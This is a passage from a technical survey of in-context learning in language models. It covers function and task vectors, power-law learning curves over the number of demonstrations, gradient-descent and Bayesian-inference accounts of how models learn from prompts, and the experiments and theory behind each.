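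The third concerns the words a function vector makes most probable. If researchers apply the model's final step to the vector, as though it were the last layer's output, they get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For many tasks the top tokens are typical answers. The capitals vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plurals vector gives "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gives words that suggest opposition, including "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The translation vector, however, gives fragments that make little sense.

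To test whether these words were enough, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that decode to the same probabilities over the top 100 tokens. Without demonstrations, accuracy on antonyms was 48.2% with the original vector but only 4.8% with the substitute. The substitute did better on capitals, with 58.1% accuracy compared with 83.2% for the original, perhaps because a list of capital cities narrows down the answer much more than a list of words about opposition.

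Substitutes that matched the vector's scores on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens recovered more on most tasks, including 39.6% on antonyms. This is not strong evidence that those scores explain the vector's effect, because the vector has only a few thousand numbers, so a substitute that matches its scores on 50,000 tokens has to resemble it closely. The result for the top 100 tokens is more informative, and it shows that favouring the most likely words is usually not enough.

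In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) added a vector from a prompt with one wording to a prompt with another, testing 4,032 such pairings across 12 tasks. Nadaf expected this to fail when the right answer could not be decoded from the model's intermediate activations. But it often succeeded even when decoding did not reveal the right answer at any intermediate layer. This fits the idea that the vector triggers further computation, although the answer could also have been present in a form that the model's final step cannot translate into words.

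### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in a consistent way, it might be possible to build a vector for a new task out of existing ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to copy the last (France), and a third is to give the capital of the first (Rome). From these three they constructed a vector for giving the capital of the last (Paris):

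$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

Subtracting the vector for copying the first item is meant to remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". The researchers did the same with seven other operations in place of "capital". The table shows GPT-J's accuracy when it is given ten demonstrations, a function vector taken from demonstrations of the combined task, or the constructed vector. Here they counted all queries, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

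| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Constructed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capital of country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Company that makes product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

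The constructed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, though only by a point on plurals, and it beat the ten demonstrations on three. On national capitals, its accuracy was nearly twice that of the demonstrations. GPT-J evidently could do this task, but the ten demonstrations often failed to bring out that ability.

But construction failed on antonyms and translation, and recovered less than a third of the model's ability on past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues suggest that construction works when separate mechanisms choose a word from the list and transform it, each responding to its own part of the vector. That would explain the successes, but not why choosing the last word combines well with some transformations and badly with others.

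### Replacing the whole state

Hendel and colleagues approached the question from learning theory. A conventional learning algorithm takes a set of examples and produces a parameter, and a separate rule then uses that parameter to answer new questions. They asked whether in-context learning can be split in the same way. If $S$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query and $T$ the transformer, the split would be

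$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The first part, $\mathcal{A}$, forms a rule from the demonstrations alone. The second part, $f$, applies the rule to the query without using the demonstrations again. In the antonym prompt, the lower layers would compute $\theta$ at the final arrow, and the upper layers would use it to map "big" to "small".

A normal run does not keep these parts separate. The lower layers can use the query while they form the rule, and the upper layers can attend to the demonstrations while they apply it. Hendel and colleagues prevented both. To get a vector that does not depend on the real query, they ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$ as $\theta$. They then ran a prompt that contained only the real query, "big", and an arrow, and replaced the stream at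 that arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$. This also erased any information about the real query already stored at the arrow, so the layers above $L$ had to read "big" from its own position and had only $\theta$ to specify the task.

They tested 18 tasks with single-token answers in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, from the LLaMA and Pythia families and GPT-J, and chose $L$ by trying every layer on separate data. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all three LLaMA models. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models achieved with ordinary demonstrations. Without the saved vector, the same prompts reached only 10–20% accuracy. On antonyms, for example, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA was right 80% of the time with demonstrations, 74% with the vector and 19% with neither.

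The vector gave some weak results that the averages don't show. The smallest Pythia model translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations but only 26% from the vector. The LLaMA models had much less trouble with translation, so the gap may depend more on the model than on the task. In a few cases, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, the vector did slightly better than the demonstrations.

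They also tested what happens when the vector and the demonstrations conflict. With demonstrations of turning a letter into the next one, the model followed the pattern 92% of the time. When the researchers kept those demonstrations in the prompt but inserted a vector for capitalizing letters, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time. It followed a vector for "first in the list" over demonstrations of "last in the list" 78% of the time, and a vector for "-ing" forms over demonstrations of the past tense 95% of the time. The upper layers could still attend to the demonstrations in these runs, but the model mostly followed the inserted vector in all three pairs of tasks, though three pairs is a small sample.

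The vectors were fairly stable. For each task, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task formed a distinct cluster. Decoding them gave less consistent results. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", which had not appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for the same task were mostly single letters and words such as "in" and "and".

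Replacing the whole stream transfers everything at that position, including the format and the expected kind of answer, so it cannot identify which component supplied the task. Todd and colleagues can trace their vector to particular heads, but they average over 100 prompts, so their vector might be less noisy than anything the model computes from a single prompt. The vectors in the replacement experiments each come from one set of demonstrations, which is closer to how people use prompts.

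Neither group explained how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that it is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. In their simple tasks, each demonstration contributed a small task signal, and the model's overall representation was roughly the sum of those signals, weighted toward demonstrations that made the task clear.

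### Newer ways to extract the vector

The original procedure for finding the heads is slow. It patches one head at a time, so each shuffled prompt needs 448 extra runs in GPT-J and many more in larger models. It may also miss heads that are useful only in combination, because it tests each head while all the others are still responding to shuffled demonstrations.

Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, adjusted the extracted vector by training it on about 20 word pairs. The adjusted vectors were better than the originals at completing word pairs that share a relation, so a sum of average outputs is not the best vector for bringing about a task. The improvement is useful in practice but less informative about in-context learning, since the model does not compute the adjusted vector when it reads a prompt.

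Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, find the heads without any shuffled prompts. Their prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". From a large collection of ordinary text, they estimate what each head normally writes at a colon, using the average attention between types of token and the average content that the head reads from each type. This estimate is the mean field. They subtract it from what the head writes on average at the final colon of the task's prompts:

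$$r_j = \bar{a}_j^{\,t} - \hat{z}_j$$

Here $\hat{z}_j$ is the estimate from ordinary text and $r_j$ is the head's deviation. Heads with large deviations behave unusually because of the demonstrations, so the researchers select the ten heads with the largest deviations. The method needs one run of the model per prompt. The deviations can also replace the average outputs in the sum, which removes the part of each head's output that would occur at any colon.

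The comparison covered six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, using 120 test queries per task and no demonstrations. Accuracy averaged 38% with the original method and 39% with the new one. The best combination, which took heads from the original method and deviations from the new one, reached 58%. Results varied widely by task. On national capitals, heads from the original method gave 91% and heads from the new method gave 1%. On French translation, the original heads gave at most 10% and the new heads up to 38%. The new method takes much less compute, but it can't simply be substituted for the original.

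In GPT-J, by contrast, both methods performed equally well on the three tasks tested, even though they shared only four to seven of their ten heads. Ten random heads had almost no effect. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified therefore have more effect than most heads in the network, but a partly different set works equally well.

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) used written instructions instead of demonstrations, such as "Find the antonym. Q: old A:". They marked the words that define the task, such as "antonym", and used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the heads that pass information from those words to the answer. This technique starts from the model's score for the right answer and works backwards through the network, dividing that score at each step among the values that produced it. It needs one forward and one backward pass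 per prompt, however many heads the model has. On the three models tested, it processed prompts 337 to 803 times as fast as patching.

When the researchers used one set of 20 heads for all tasks, the heads chosen this way also gave higher accuracy, by up to 19 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when they chose a separate set for each task. The two methods again selected mostly different heads.

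Pham and colleagues also changed how the heads' outputs are inserted. The original method adds their sum at one layer, whereas Pham and colleagues put each head's average output back at that head's own place in the network. This raised accuracy in every comparison, by up to 16 points, and removed the need to search for the best layer. Adler and colleagues also found an improvement in Gemma-2-2B with vectors from demonstrations. Average accuracy was 57.0% when they returned each head's contribution to its own layer, compared with 44.2% for the single sum. The single vector is a convenient simplification, since some of what the heads contribute depends on where in the network it is added.

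Accuracy can also understate how well a vector conveys the task. Pham and colleagues checked all 41 antonym queries that their best method got wrong. In 26 of them, the model had given a different but acceptable opposite, such as "bad" where the answer key had "evil", or the beginning of one, such as "non". Six of the other errors were words close in meaning to the query, such as "enormous" for "huge".

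### Reproductions in later models

Researchers have since found the basic effect in several model families newer than Llama 2 and GPT-J. Adler and colleagues found it in Gemma-2-2B using demonstrations. Nadaf found it in six models from three families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using vectors calculated as differences between average activations instead of sums of head outputs. Pham and colleagues found that vectors from instructions work in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. This evidence is less direct, because earlier research had found that instructions and demonstrations rely on mostly different heads. The later models named here all have fewer than 10 billion weights, so the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 is still the largest model in these experiments.

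The effect is weaker in very small models. Adler and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, which names the correct national capital about half the time when it has demonstrations. With their vector and no demonstrations, it answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but only one answer was correct.

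## The view that learning from the prompt follows a power law

Work on induction heads and function vectors describes what happens inside a model when it reads one prompt. Other researchers have studied how much each further demonstration improves the model's predictions. Their main finding is that the remaining error often falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations. The first few demonstrations help a lot, but each later halving of the error takes several times as many demonstrations as the previous one.

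### The two fitted curves

The simple form of the power law is

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

where $L(n)$ is the loss after $n$ demonstrations. $K$ is the floor, the loss that would remain however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Some of it may be unavoidable, since "big" has more than one acceptable opposite and examples can't always tell the model which one the answer key has. $C$ is the excess over the floor after one demonstration, and the exponent $a$ determines how fast this excess shrinks. Doubling $n$ multiplies it by $2^{-a}$, whether from 2 to 4 demonstrations or from 200 to 400.

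Suppose that $C = 2$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0.1$. The excess then halves each time the number of demonstrations quadruples.

| Demonstrations | Loss | Loss minus floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The first three additional demonstrations lower the loss by 1.0, while the last 192 lower it by only 0.125.

To check for a power law, researchers usually plot both quantities on logarithmic axes, because

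$$\ln\left(L(n) - K\right) = \ln C - a \ln n$$

is a straight line with slope $-a$. The line is straight only after subtracting the floor. If a researcher plots the raw losses in the table, the slope between neighbouring points is −0.47 at first and −0.32 at the end, so the curve bends and any single exponent read from it is too small. Subtracting too much bends it the other way. With a floor of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the slope goes from −0.54 to −1.29. Nobody knows $K$ in advance, so the fit has to estimate it along with $C$ and $a$. If the data cover only a short range of $n$, a low floor with a small exponent may fit about as well as a higher floor with a larger one.

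The simple form also fails at $n = 0$, where it gives an infinite loss. A bounded version avoids this:

$$L(n) = C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-a} + K$$

Here $C$ is the excess with no demonstrations, and $n_c$ is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the curve begins to fall like a power law. Well below $n_c$ the loss hardly changes, and well above it the curve is close to the simple form. With the same $C$, $a$ and $K$ as before and $n_c = 4$, the loss is 2.1 with no demonstrations, 1.1 with 12, 0.6 with 60 and 0.35 with 252.

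*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) fits errors with $A/(n + n_0) + B$, which is the bounded form with the exponent fixed at 1. The paper estimates how many extra demonstrations a written task description is worth. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with eight demonstrations in the prompt, the estimate was 17 when the researchers interpolated between measured points but 9.2 when they used the fitted curve. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in the number of demonstrations. In four other models, error rose between one and two demonstrations when the prompt also contained a description, and neither form of the power law can reproduce a rise.

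### Loss by position in ordinary text

One of the earlier measurements used no demonstrations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the average loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens. They fitted the simple form to six models of different sizes, with token position in place of $n$. The last column of the table below gives the token-loss difference, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, calculated from their fitted curves.

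| Model, smallest to largest | Floor $K$ | $C$ | Exponent $a$ | Implied token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

The token-loss difference is almost the same for all six models, even though the larger ones have lower floors and steeper learning curves. The difference is also close to the 0.4 that Olsson and colleagues found in every model with more than one layer.

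It is less clear that these curves describe learning. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the power law may come from correlations in language, or from something more general about the architecture and its training. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) supports the first explanation. Loss fell as a power law plus a constant across the frames of a video, as it does across the tokens of a text. It did not follow this pattern across the pixels of an image, where it was highest for the first pixels and near the centre. The models were of the same general kind, so the difference seems to come from the data.

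*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases a theory on this idea. It assumes that uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, falls as a power law in $n$ towards a fixed value. If so, even the loss of a perfect predictor with nothing left to learn would follow a power law in token position, because longer contexts contain more information about the next token.

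The start of the curve also depends on how a model was trained. Kaplan and colleagues found that modest-sized models trained on passages of only eight tokens could beat their largest models trained on passages of 1,024 tokens at predicting the very first tokens, apparently because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) fits a hyperbolic curve instead of a power law to loss by position in small models, including ones with 9.8 million and 58 million weights.

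### Predicting a series of numbers

A better test of learning uses prompts that follow a known rule, so that researchers can compare the model's predictions with the right ones. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave LLaMA-13b series of about 1,000 numbers from simulated physical and mathematical systems, with no instructions. One was the noisy logistic map, a simple model of population growth in which each value depends on the last:

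$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t\,(1 - x_t)$$

with a small random disturbance at each step. Each pair of neighbouring numbers works like a demonstration, with $x_t$ as the input and $x_{t+1}$ as the output.

The researchers wrote most of the numbers with three digits. The model's probabilities for the first digit divide the possible values into ten ranges, its probabilities for the second digit divide each of those into ten, and so on. From these they built the model's full probability distribution for the next number, $\tilde{p}$, and compared it to the true distribution, $p$, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

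$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(x)\,\tilde{p}(x)}\;dx$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. For systems without randomness, the measure was the squared difference between the true next value and the average of the model's predictions.

They ran ten series for each system and fitted a power law with no floor. Leaving out the floor is easier to justify here than for ordinary text, because a model that had fully learned the rule would have zero error. The power law fit most of the curves well, including those for the logistic map with and without noise, random jumps between four states, and one coordinate of the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection.

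The model is very unlikely to have memorised the series, because there are about $10^{3000}$ possible series of a thousand three-digit numbers and the training data contained about $10^{12}$ tokens. The model also learned how much the next value varies, as well as its average. In the noisy logistic map, the size of the random variation depends on the current value, and the model's predictions reflected this. With long series, its predictions were better than those of small neural networks trained on the same series, even though those networks had the correct bell-shaped distribution built in.

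But the curves did not always keep falling. The error levelled off after about 100 steps for two kinds of Brownian motion, a random walk without a stable range. Liu and colleagues think this is because such a walk drifts into values that the earlier part of the prompt doesn't cover, whereas the other systems settle into a stable distribution. This is plausible, and suggests that the power law depends on later examples resembling earlier ones. The loss also stopped falling much for random jumps among nine or more states, in both LLaMA-13b and a version with 70 billion weights.

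The results are good evidence that a model trained mostly on text can gradually learn a new numerical rule from its prompt. However, the curves span at most three powers of ten in the number of steps, and a time series is an unusual prompt. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to series whose next value depends on a hidden state.

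### Ordinary tasks and very long prompts

For more ordinary tasks, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) cites power-law fits by Anil and colleagues (2024), which relate the log-probability of the next token to the size of the context.

Accuracy can also keep rising as the prompt gets longer. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance continued to improve with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with a large number of possible labels. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains from prompts of a similar size on both classification and open-ended tasks. It also reports that next-token loss can be a poor predictor of task performance.

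This mismatch is to be expected, because accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. Long answers distort the curve in another way. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, all of which must be right, and the chance of an error on each token is $0.1\,n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations, the model gets 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88% of answers right. Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the error rate per token, but the share of wrong answers falls by 27% after the first increase and by 47% after the last. On logarithmic axes, the share of wrong answers therefore forms a curve even though the error rate per token forms a straight line. Many-shot accuracy results show that learning can continue over very long prompts, but they are weak evidence about whether it follows a power law.

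### Why a power law is not surprising in itself

A curve that fits well doesn't explain why the model learns at that rate. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) points out that earlier work had not derived the curve from a claim about the model's algorithm, and derives one from the assumption that the model performs Bayesian inference.

Even very simple learners produce power laws. A learner that estimates how often a label is "Yes" from $n$ independent examples is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Near the right value, the extra loss grows with the square of this error, so the extra loss falls as $1/n$. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that the same is true for practically any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters. The exponent is then 1 for the usual log loss and 0.5 for the absolute error.

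An exponent of 1 therefore needs little explanation. The exponents of 0.47 to 0.62 that Kaplan and colleagues measured are harder to explain, because they describe log loss and are well below 1. But the tokens in a passage are not independent examples of one task, so the simple argument may not apply to them.

### Gradient descent on the demonstrations

One candidate for the algorithm is gradient descent, the procedure used to train the model's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed this in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). The weights stay fixed, while a provisional rule that exists only in the activations changes from layer to layer.

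Researchers usually study this idea with linear regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them, $y = w \cdot x$. The weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt, and the model has to work them out from $P$ demonstrations. Gradient descent starts with a guess of zero for $w$ and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the squared error on the demonstrations. After one step, its prediction for the query $x_\star$ is

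$$f(x_\star) = \frac{\eta}{P} \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} (x_\star \cdot x_\mu)\, y_\mu$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. This looks a lot like attention. The weight on each demonstration is the similarity between its input and the query, and the content that the head copies is the demonstrated output. An induction head that matches approximately would put most of its weight on the closest demonstration, whereas this head combines all of them.

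The second step uses the errors that remain after the first. The same layer can also compute these errors at the positions of the demonstrations, by subtracting the current prediction from each $y_\mu$. The next layer then does the same calculation on them, so a model with $L$ layers can take $L$ steps.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the demonstrations are $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, so the correct weight is 2. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first step gives a weight of 1. This leaves errors of 1 and 2, which the second step uses to move the weight to 1.5. The third step moves it to 1.75. Each layer halves the weight's distance from 2. For a query of 3, the successive predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and the correct answer is 6.

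This shows that attention layers can carry out gradient descent, but it doesn't show that language models do so. Real attention weights are positive and sum to one, while the calculation above needs weights that can be negative and of any size. Theorists therefore use linear attention, which drops these constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest that their power laws may reflect an algorithm such as gradient descent, but they leave open which algorithm it is.

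### What sets the exponent in regression

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculate the learning curve for this kind of model. They train it on many regression prompts and work out the loss on new ones when the numbers of demonstrations and dimensions are both large. The result depends on what the training prompts have in common.

In the simplest case, inputs vary equally in all directions and the answers contain no noise. Training then reduces to choosing one number, the overall step size $\gamma$. For a model with one layer, the average loss works out as

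$$1 - 2\gamma + \gamma^2\left(1 + \frac{D}{P}\right)$$

and the best choice of $\gamma$ gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(1 + \frac{P}{D}\right)^{-1}$$

The paper prints an exponent of −2 here, but its own general formula for the loss gives −1. The loss is therefore the bounded power law with $C = 1$, $a = 1$ and $K = 0$, where $n_c$ equals $D$, the number of unknown weights. With 32 unknowns, the loss falls to half its initial value after 32 demonstrations and to a quarter after 96.

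A very deep model does much better. Its loss is $1 - P/D$, which falls in a straight line, not as a power law, and reaches zero when the number of demonstrations $P$ equals the number of unknowns $D$, just as 32 equations are enough to solve for 32 unknowns. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to find the exact rule, and in this setting the one-layer curve has a slow tail because the model takes too few steps. The general formula implies that the tail gets steeper with each layer, eventually falling about as $(P/D)^{-L}$ for a model with $L$ layers. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss reaches zero at every depth.

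Inputs to real tasks vary more in some directions than in others. If the pattern of variation is the same in every training prompt, the model can store it in its weights and correct for it, and one layer is again enough when the prompt is very long. But when Bordelon and colleagues tested such models on inputs with a different pattern, the loss rose at every depth.

In the third case, the pattern is rotated at random for each prompt, so the weights can't store it and the model has to learn a general procedure. The loss is then approximately a sum of power laws:

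$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{c_P}{P^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{\nu\beta}} + \frac{c_t}{t^{\beta/(2+\beta)}}$$

The four terms depend on the number of demonstrations $P$, the model's depth $L$ and width $N$, and the number of training steps $t$. The constants $\nu$ and $\beta$ describe the tasks. If the directions are ordered from most to least variable, the variation in the $k$-th is proportional to $k^{-\nu}$, and the part of the answer that depends on directions after the $k$-th is proportional to $k^{-\nu\beta}$.

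The exponent for demonstrations, $\nu\beta$, therefore depends on the tasks and not on the size of the model. Roughly, the model learns from $P$ demonstrations how the answer depends on the first $P$ directions, and the error that is left comes from the later directions. The curve is steeper when the answer depends mostly on a few directions than when it depends a little on very many.

For a given trained model, the other three terms are constant, so they add up to a floor. In this theory, part of $K$ therefore comes from the model's limits rather than from ambiguity in the task. For example, if $\nu = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of demonstrations cuts the demonstration term to a quarter but doesn't change the depth term. Quadrupling the number of layers halves the depth term, which helps even with unlimited demonstrations.

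All of this assumes that the model learned a general procedure in training. Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed a one-layer model of this kind. Bordelon and colleagues describe that work as examining how many different tasks the training data must contain before the model can handle new ones.

The calculations match small trained models, and depth also helped in experiments with ordinary attention. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear tasks and linear attention. A larger problem in applying it to language models is probably that demonstrations can serve a different purpose there. In regression, the model has to estimate $w$ from the prompt because it appears nowhere else, whereas in the antonym prompt it only needs to find out that antonyms are wanted. It isn't obvious how to count the unknowns in that prompt, or why they should be spread over many directions.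 The theory fits the number series better, because there the model does have to learn an unfamiliar rule.

### Rare items and heavy tails

Hutter gets power laws from a learner that does no calculation at all. It memorises each item along with its label, and gives the right label if it meets the item again. It fails on every new item. If item $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples is

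$$E(n) = \sum_i \theta_i\,(1 - \theta_i)^n$$

The factor $(1 - \theta_i)^n$ is the probability that the item has not appeared so far, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that it comes next.

If there are only ten items, all equally common, the error is $0.9^n$. It falls to 35% after 10 examples, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. This is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. The result changes when a few items are common and a great many are rare, as with words in a language. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then approximately

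$$E(n) \propto n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the regression theory.) After $n$ examples, the learner has probably seen most items with a frequency above $1/n$, and nearly all its errors come from rarer ones. With $\alpha = 1$ the exponent is 0.5, as in the worked example, and with $\alpha = 1/3$ it is 0.25. Any exponent between 0 and 1 is possible, depending on how heavy the tail is. When frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is 1.

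The model was meant for training sets and applies only partly to prompts. A learner that only memorises could answer the query "big" only if it had appeared in the demonstrations, whereas GPT-J correctly answers most queries that had not. The model may be more useful for classification with many labels, because a demonstration is often the only way to learn that a label exists or how the dataset uses it, and a short prompt will leave out the rare labels. This could be one reason why Bertsch and colleagues found continued gains on datasets with many labels, although their result doesn't show that rare labels determine the rate of improvement.

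Hutter also shows that single learning curves get noisier, relative to the error that remains, as $n$ grows. If a model is wrong on 1% of queries, a test with 100 queries will often show zero or two errors instead of one. Researchers therefore need to average over many prompts to measure the tail of the curve, which best distinguishes a power law from faster decay.

Averaging can also create a power law. In the formula for $E(n)$, each item's contribution decays exponentially, and the sum follows a power law only because the contributions of rare items decay much more slowly than those of common ones. Similarly, even if a model's error on each task fell exponentially, its average error over easy and hard tasks could look like a power law. A good fit to the average is therefore weak evidence of how the model learns any one task.

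## The view that the model infers which task it is being shown

On the Bayesian view, a language model has learned many tasks before it sees a prompt, and the demonstrations tell it which of them it faces. The weight that the model gives to each task before any demonstrations is its prior. Every demonstration shifts weight towards the tasks that make it likely, and the weights that result are the posterior. "hot → cold" is likely if the task is to give antonyms and very unlikely if it is to give synonyms, so it moves weight from synonyms to antonyms. The model then answers the query with a weighted average of what each task predicts:

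$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $\theta$ runs over the tasks and $y$ is a possible answer.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why predicting ordinary text might teach a model to infer which task it is being shown. The sentences of a document usually have something in common, which the paper calls a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that infers the kind of document early will predict the rest better. The same inference leads it to predict "Polish" after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was".

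### How the right task wins

Prompts pose a difficulty for this view because they don't look like training documents. In a biography, "German" might lead to "physicist", but rarely to another person's name. The jump from one demonstration to the next is therefore improbable under every concept, and could even be evidence against the right one.

Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept can still win. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the demonstrations and $\theta$ some other concept. After $n$ demonstrations, the evidence has multiplied the weight of $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ by

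$$\exp\left(n\, r_n(\theta)\right), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the relative weight of $\theta$ shrinks exponentially. A sufficient condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how differently the two concepts predict the $j$-th token. The terms on the right are upper bounds on the misleading evidence from the unusual start of each demonstration and from the separator before it. Longer demonstrations add only to the left side, which makes the condition easier to meet. If the condition holds for every other concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows.

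All the tokens of a demonstration count as evidence, including those of its input. This may partly explain why GPT-J did much better with shuffled answers than with no demonstrations in the tests by Todd and colleagues. Shuffled pairs of countries and capitals still suggest a task about countries and capitals.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and that this text includes the concept behind the prompt. It also covers only the limit as the number of demonstrations grows very large.

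### A synthetic test

To test the theory on trained networks, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC. Its text comes from five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Each process represents one concept. The training set has 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, and each document comes from a single process. A prompt contains up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens, all from the same process, and the network has to predict the last token of a new example.

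Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 of the longest demonstrations, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads, reached 96%, so induction heads can't be the only way for a network to learn from examples in its input. The LSTM may have had an advantage because it works somewhat like a hidden Markov model.

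Xie and colleagues then changed the training data to see what in-context learning depends on. Demonstrations no longer helped when they trained a 4-layer transformer on only one of the five processes, or on random text, even though the random text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning seems to require training in which the network has to infer which of several processes produced the text.

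Learning also failed when the demonstrations came from five new processes that the training text didn't include. This is the main limit of the view, because a model that only chooses among tasks it has already learned can't learn a new one. That limit is hard to reconcile with the finding by Liu and colleagues that LLaMA gradually learned numerical rules from series it had almost certainly never seen. A defender of the Bayesian view can reply that a large model has learned whole families of tasks. If it has learned the general form of the logistic map, it only has to infer the value of $r$ from the series. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to refute, since one can describe almost any successful learning as a choice from a large enough family.

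The simple picture of weights shifting towards the right task doesn't explain two other results. Reordering the same four demonstrations could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In a variant with 12 processes and more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, but it recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format causes the initial drop. GPT-3 shows both effects on some tasks.

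### A learning curve from Bayes' rule

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* goes beyond the limit and derives the whole curve. With two tasks, the derivation takes only a few lines. Let the right task have prior $\rho^+$ and give each demonstration a probability of $P^+$. The wrong task has prior $\rho^- = 1 - \rho^+$ and gives each demonstration a lower probability, $P^-$. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability of all $n$ is $(P^+)^n$ under the right task and $(P^-)^n$ under the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight on the right task is

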